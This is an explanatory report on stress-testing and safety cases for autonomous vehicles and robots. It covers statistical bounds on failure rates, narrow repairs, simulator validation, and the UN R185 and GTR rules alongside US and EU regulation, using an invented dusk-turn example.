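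Records of past failures can also mislead when they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. A record may show that this software made a mistake without showing whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

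### Clean runs from an older version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim is about. CBI lets a developer give some weight to results from an old version if the developer has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. In the 2020 study, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the new one is as safe as human drivers.

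| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update thus adds 19 million miles to the required driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the developer no longer has direct prior evidence that the new version meets the engineering target.

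Old results also lose value when the same software moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and must be assessed for spring and summer. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous. A thousand earlier scenarios without failure then replace only about 120 new ones.

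### Repairing and retesting

After a search finds failures, engineers usually change the software and rerun the failing cases. If they all pass, the engineers may have fixed the cause, or the software may have learned to handle those cases and little else.

Uesato and colleagues found this problem in one of the five humanoids they tested. It never fell when they replayed every starting position that had caused a fall in training, but random testing showed that it could still fall.

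Other tests of learned systems support the same conclusion. After Fei and colleagues retrained the robot, it improved far more under the changes included in its new training than under one that was left out. In the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues, the modified software seemed much safer until they retrained the adversary.

Genuine repairs may also do little to make a system safer, because a search could find many faults that would almost never cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average.

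They also present a simple model of testing and repair, in which a fix removes a fault completely and adds no new ones. If a car's only fault causes a failure in 1 in 1,000 random runs, then 3,000 random runs followed by a fix reduce the expected failure probability to

$$0.001 \times (1-0.001)^{3{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or 1 in 20,000, because there is a 5% chance that the tests miss the fault. A search does better than this only if each of its runs has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the fault. The advantage disappears if engineers fix only the cases that the search happened to find.

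Testers can check whether a repair is too narrow by withholding some of the failures from the engineers. Suppose a search finds 40 settings of the dusk turn in which the car comes too close to the pedestrian. The tester gives the engineers 20 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the other 20 secret. If the repaired car passes all 20 that the engineers saw but only 12 of the others, the repair is too narrow.

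These held-out cases belong to a failure type that the search had already found, so they can't reveal new types. To find those, the tester needs fresh random scenarios and a search that has adapted to the repaired software. Held-out cases also lose their value once engineers adjust the software in response to the results, because the cases have then become part of its development.

Repeated use distorts the $3/n$ bound too. A version that fails in 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random runs. If a developer tries 20 such versions, and their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer picks that version and reports its clean result, it passed by luck and is no safer than the others. Testing it on 3,000 new random runs would probably reveal a failure, since it again has only a 5% chance of passing them all.

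Such a retest takes 25 hours on one computer at 30 seconds a run, so a developer can easily repeat it for every release. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 million would require 30 million fresh runs for each retest, or more than 28 years on one computer.

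## How stress-test results enter decisions to deploy

A developer whose car passes 3,000 simulated runs still has to decide whether those results justify putting it on the road. A safety case sets out the reasoning by breaking a claim about safety into smaller claims, giving the evidence for each, and explaining why that evidence is enough. Stress tests supply part of the evidence, but the argument also depends on assumptions, and a useful safety case states what would prove them wrong.

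### A safety case for the dusk turn

Suppose a developer claims that, on dry streets in one city, its car has an avoidable failure less than once in every 1,000 times a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while the car is turning right at dusk. A failure still means that the car, while moving, comes within 0.5 metres of the pedestrian. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
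|---|---|---|
| The tests include the conditions that matter | Every pair of listed conditions appears in at least one test | A condition missing from the list, such as a child on a scooter |
| Avoidable failures are rare in simulated traffic | None in 3,000 random runs, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence | Real pedestrians hurry more often than simulated ones |
| A determined search finds no avoidable failure | None in 20,000 runs of a search that found 18 of 20 planted faults | The remaining faults are harder to find than the planted ones |
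| Runs that pass in simulation would pass in reality | Testers repeated 300 random passing runs on a track and all passed, so fewer than 1% are wrong with 95% confidence | Glare on real streets that was absent on the track |
| The results apply to the software on the road | Every test used release 12 | Any later update |

Each row looks sound, but together they don't support the claim. A real failure can come from a run that fails in simulation or from one that wrongly passes there, so

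$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{fails in simulation}) + P(\text{passes in simulation, fails in reality}) < 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011.$$

That is about 1 in 90. The confidence is also lower. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

More simulation would barely help, since the track evidence alone can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. To support the original claim, the developer could bring each term below 1 in 2,000. That takes 6,000 random runs without a failure in simulation, or 50 hours on one computer, and another 6,000 on the track. Fremont and colleagues completed about 25 runs in half a day, and at that pace the track runs would take 240 half-days.

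The search runs aren't random draws, so they aren't part of this sum, but they make it less likely that the car has a serious weakness that 3,000 ordinary runs would rarely expose.

A developer who can't do 6,000 track runs could instead measure how much track and simulation results differ. If the real car never stopped more than 0.6 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one, the developer could require a robustness value of at least +0.6 in every simulated run. This needs fewer track runs but assumes that no larger difference will ever occur. In one test by Fremont and colleagues, the real gap was almost 4 metres smaller than the simulated one.

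Some of the assumptions can be checked only once the cars are in service. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposes stages of regulation that include monitoring to collect data for testing the safety case's assumptions. TRL, a British transport research company, proposes that the manufacturer's safety case specify any extra monitoring needed to support its arguments. For the dusk turn, the cars could record how often pedestrians hurry. The developer could commit in advance to having the cars avoid right turns past parked vans at dusk if that rate is twice the one in the traffic model.

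### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two instruments built around the safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 international agreement, and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on ADS falls under one from 1998. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that their rules are identical. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

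Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on scenarios, which require the manufacturer to describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and faults such as a broken sensor. The manufacturer must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge that the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries reasonably well.

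In the quoted paragraphs, the manufacturer chooses the metric and the target. One of the four-run plans for the dusk turn scored 100% by tags and 50% by pairs, and a manufacturer could report whichever figure looked better. An assessor therefore needs to ask why the manufacturer chose its metric.

R185 requires assessors to check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Road tests are part of that evidence, although a mileage total alone would not be enough. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes R185 but goes further than the text when it says that miles driven are not evidence.

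According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft global technical regulation (GTR) requires simulators to be credible and their limitations to be understood. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. But the GTR contains no numerical performance requirements, so an authority would have to judge for itself whether 300 track runs are enough to validate a simulator.

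An assessor can also run *confirmatory tests* to check what the manufacturer reported. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal for explaining this part of R185 would allow these tests to be virtual and to take place inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed wording under which the tests verify that the manufacturer's testing was accurate. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, the tests can expose a misreported result but not a problem caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as lens glare.

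Sidley quotes another requirement that affects adversarial testing: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A pedestrian running into a stopped car would presumably not violate it. But the system must also try to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions, so testers need to keep those collisions in their results.

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. They must use what they learn to update the hazards in the safety case. The cars must also record safety data. Authorities can therefore discover that a simulated result was wrong, but only after the cars are on the road.

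### When and where the UN rules apply

As of early October 2026, R185 is still a draft. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. R185 becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The Korea Herald counts 62 parties, so blocking R185 would take at least 13 objections. A country can also opt out without blocking the others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported an earlier date in June, saying the new framework would enter into force in roughly one month.

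R185 will then cover cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can generally be sold in the others without further checks. A vehicle approved after a weak assessment in one country could therefore be sold in many others. GlobalAutoRegs lists unfinished work, including a review of mutual recognition, as well as the requirements for safety cases and monitoring.

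The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement, but they voted for the GTR. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 12 parties supported it and three abstained. The vote established the GTR immediately but did not change any country's law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a domestic process to adopt all or part of the GTR, and must notify the forum if it finds it can't. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition.

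Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements than the GTR. According to the European Union text, the EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging virtual tests.

Guidance on applying the two instruments was due to go to the responsible working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The draft covers simulator credibility and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs says it adds no new obligations, so it may make assessments more consistent but can't supply the missing numerical limits.

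### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation sets performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS). No federal authority has to approve a developer's safety case or stress-test results before its cars carry passengers. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global technical regulation (GTR) into its own regulations, although the text may influence what US regulators regard as good evidence.

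The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a voluntary alternative, the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies would have reported and disclosed more in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards, and independent assessors would have had a role. The program could have let someone outside the company see stress-test results. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, because it expected few companies to take part.

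Mondaq (2026) quotes carmakers warning that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, and the National Safety Council asking for the programme to be mandatory. The article dates the original proposal to 15 January 2026, but the year is almost certainly wrong. A news list on GlobalAutoRegs' page *UN Regulation No. 5* says NHTSA proposed the national programme on 20 December 2024, so 15 January is probably the date of its formal publication in 2025.

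In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data and develop a national performance standard. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports a $5 million investment and quotes NHTSA's administrator saying that the agency is still creating performance requirements. While the standard is being developed, the agency is allowing Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, subject to oversight.

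Federal oversight mostly begins after something goes wrong. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires manufacturers and operators to report incidents involving automated systems. The agency can then demand simulation records, as it did after Waymo's cars passed school buses. Under the UN rules, an authority could ask for the same records before approving the car.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

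US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. For example, the brake standard requires a parking brake to hold the vehicle still for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill. Any laboratory can repeat the test, and the manufacturer can't choose a gentler slope. In a safety case, by contrast, the manufacturer writes the claim, picks the coverage metric and sets the target. An authority with few engineers may struggle to see what the manufacturer left out.

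Supporters of safety cases can answer that driving has no equivalent of the 20% slope. Engineers who know the 50 scenarios in a fixed test can tune the software until it passes all 50, but it may improve little in other situations. Even if the 50 were fresh random draws from traffic, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Different ODDs also need different tests. A list written for motorways would be little use for testing a city robotaxi that stays on 25 mph streets.

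A document from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2023), discusses whether a short list of scenarios is compatible with a calculation of overall risk. The calculation weights each event by its frequency and severity, but the list leaves out frequency. The document mentions one reason to choose scenarios anyway: they resemble the manoeuvres in driving lessons and licence exams. This seems a good reason, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus should fail the test even if school buses appear on very few of its trips. But passing such an exam is a minimum and doesn't replace an estimate of how often the car fails.

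Regulators can use more than one kind of test. IRT SystemX (2020), in a presentation of French views, recommended combining predefined standard tests with tests designed for the system's particular use. Balcombe (2020) described a plan to run most scenarios in simulation and repeat a small selection on a track to validate the simulator. The UN's rules for driver assistance systems, published by the European Union, already specify physical tests and give principles for judging virtual ones, although a human driver remains responsible in those cars.

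A test can also be objective even if no one knows its exact settings in advance. A regulator could publish the ranges for the dusk turn and the rule for passing, then draw 300 settings at random after the developer submits its software. Every developer would face the same rule, and none could tune its software to the exact settings, as it could with a published list. The regulator would still need a safety case for conditions outside those ranges.

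### Rules for robots

The UN instruments apply to road vehicles, so they don't cover robot arms in kitchens or factories. The technical guidance in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* doesn't cover them either. It applies to trucks and buses but not motorcycles.

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers robots and is due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Control systems must withstand expected operating stresses and outside influences. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer tested it. Results like those of Fei and colleagues, who changed the lighting, camera viewpoint and object layout, could form part of that file. But the regulation doesn't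 specify a lighting range or coverage target, or require an adversarial search.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, focuses on protective measures such as guards, safe stops, and limits on speed and force. These can protect a person even when the robot's vision fails, which reduces the need for tests in poor light. They do less to prevent failures in the task itself. A robot that drops a cup of boiling water may have stayed within every speed and force limit, so the manufacturer would have to identify that hazard in its own risk assessment.

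### What a decision-maker needs to see

The person who approves a release rarely has time to read a whole safety case. HORIBA MIRA suggests giving the regulator a shorter report because the full case may be impractical to examine. A short report is useful only if it includes the facts that could change the decision. The table continues the invented example and includes a repair between the first search and release 12.

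| Item | Entry for the dusk turn | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Sun −6° to +5°, van 6 to 20 m past the corner, delay 0 to 4 s, walking speed 0.8 to 2.0 m/s, dry road | The results don't cover rain or a van 4 m from the corner |
| Distributions | Pedestrians hurry with probability 0.015 per half-second, based on 2,000 recorded crossings | At 0.03, a crash that needs two hurried steps is four times as likely |
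| Simulator validation | On the track, 300 of 300 random simulated passes also passed, and 15 of 20 simulated failures also failed | Checking only the failures would miss false confidence |
| Search budget | 20,000 runs before the repair and 20,000 after it, by a search that found 18 of 20 planted faults | Finding nothing in 200 runs would mean little |
| Failures | 40 before the repair, of which 35 were avoidable, with the settings and impact speed of each | The reader can check how the developer decided what was avoidable |
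| Retests | Release 12 passed all 20 withheld cases and had no avoidable failure in 3,000 new random runs | Passing only the cases engineers had seen could mean a narrow repair |

The entry on failures should name the reference driver or controller used to judge whether each failure was avoidable. If five failures count as unavoidable only because the reference driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, the decision-maker should know that a driver who reacts in one second would have avoided some of them. The retest entry should include releases that failed, because a single release may pass by chance.

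Someone outside the company must also be able to repeat the tests. The international standard described in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* calls for test cases with unique identifiers, objectives, inputs, steps, platforms and expected results. With that information and access to the software and simulator, an assessor could rerun any of the 40 failed tests.

The first page should give the upper limit on the failure rate that the combined evidence supports, along with its confidence level. For the dusk turn, that limit is 1 in 90, with at least 90% confidence. If the page gave only "no avoidable failures in 3,000 runs", a reader who knows the $3/n$ bound would infer a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is 11 times lower than the simulated and track runs together support.
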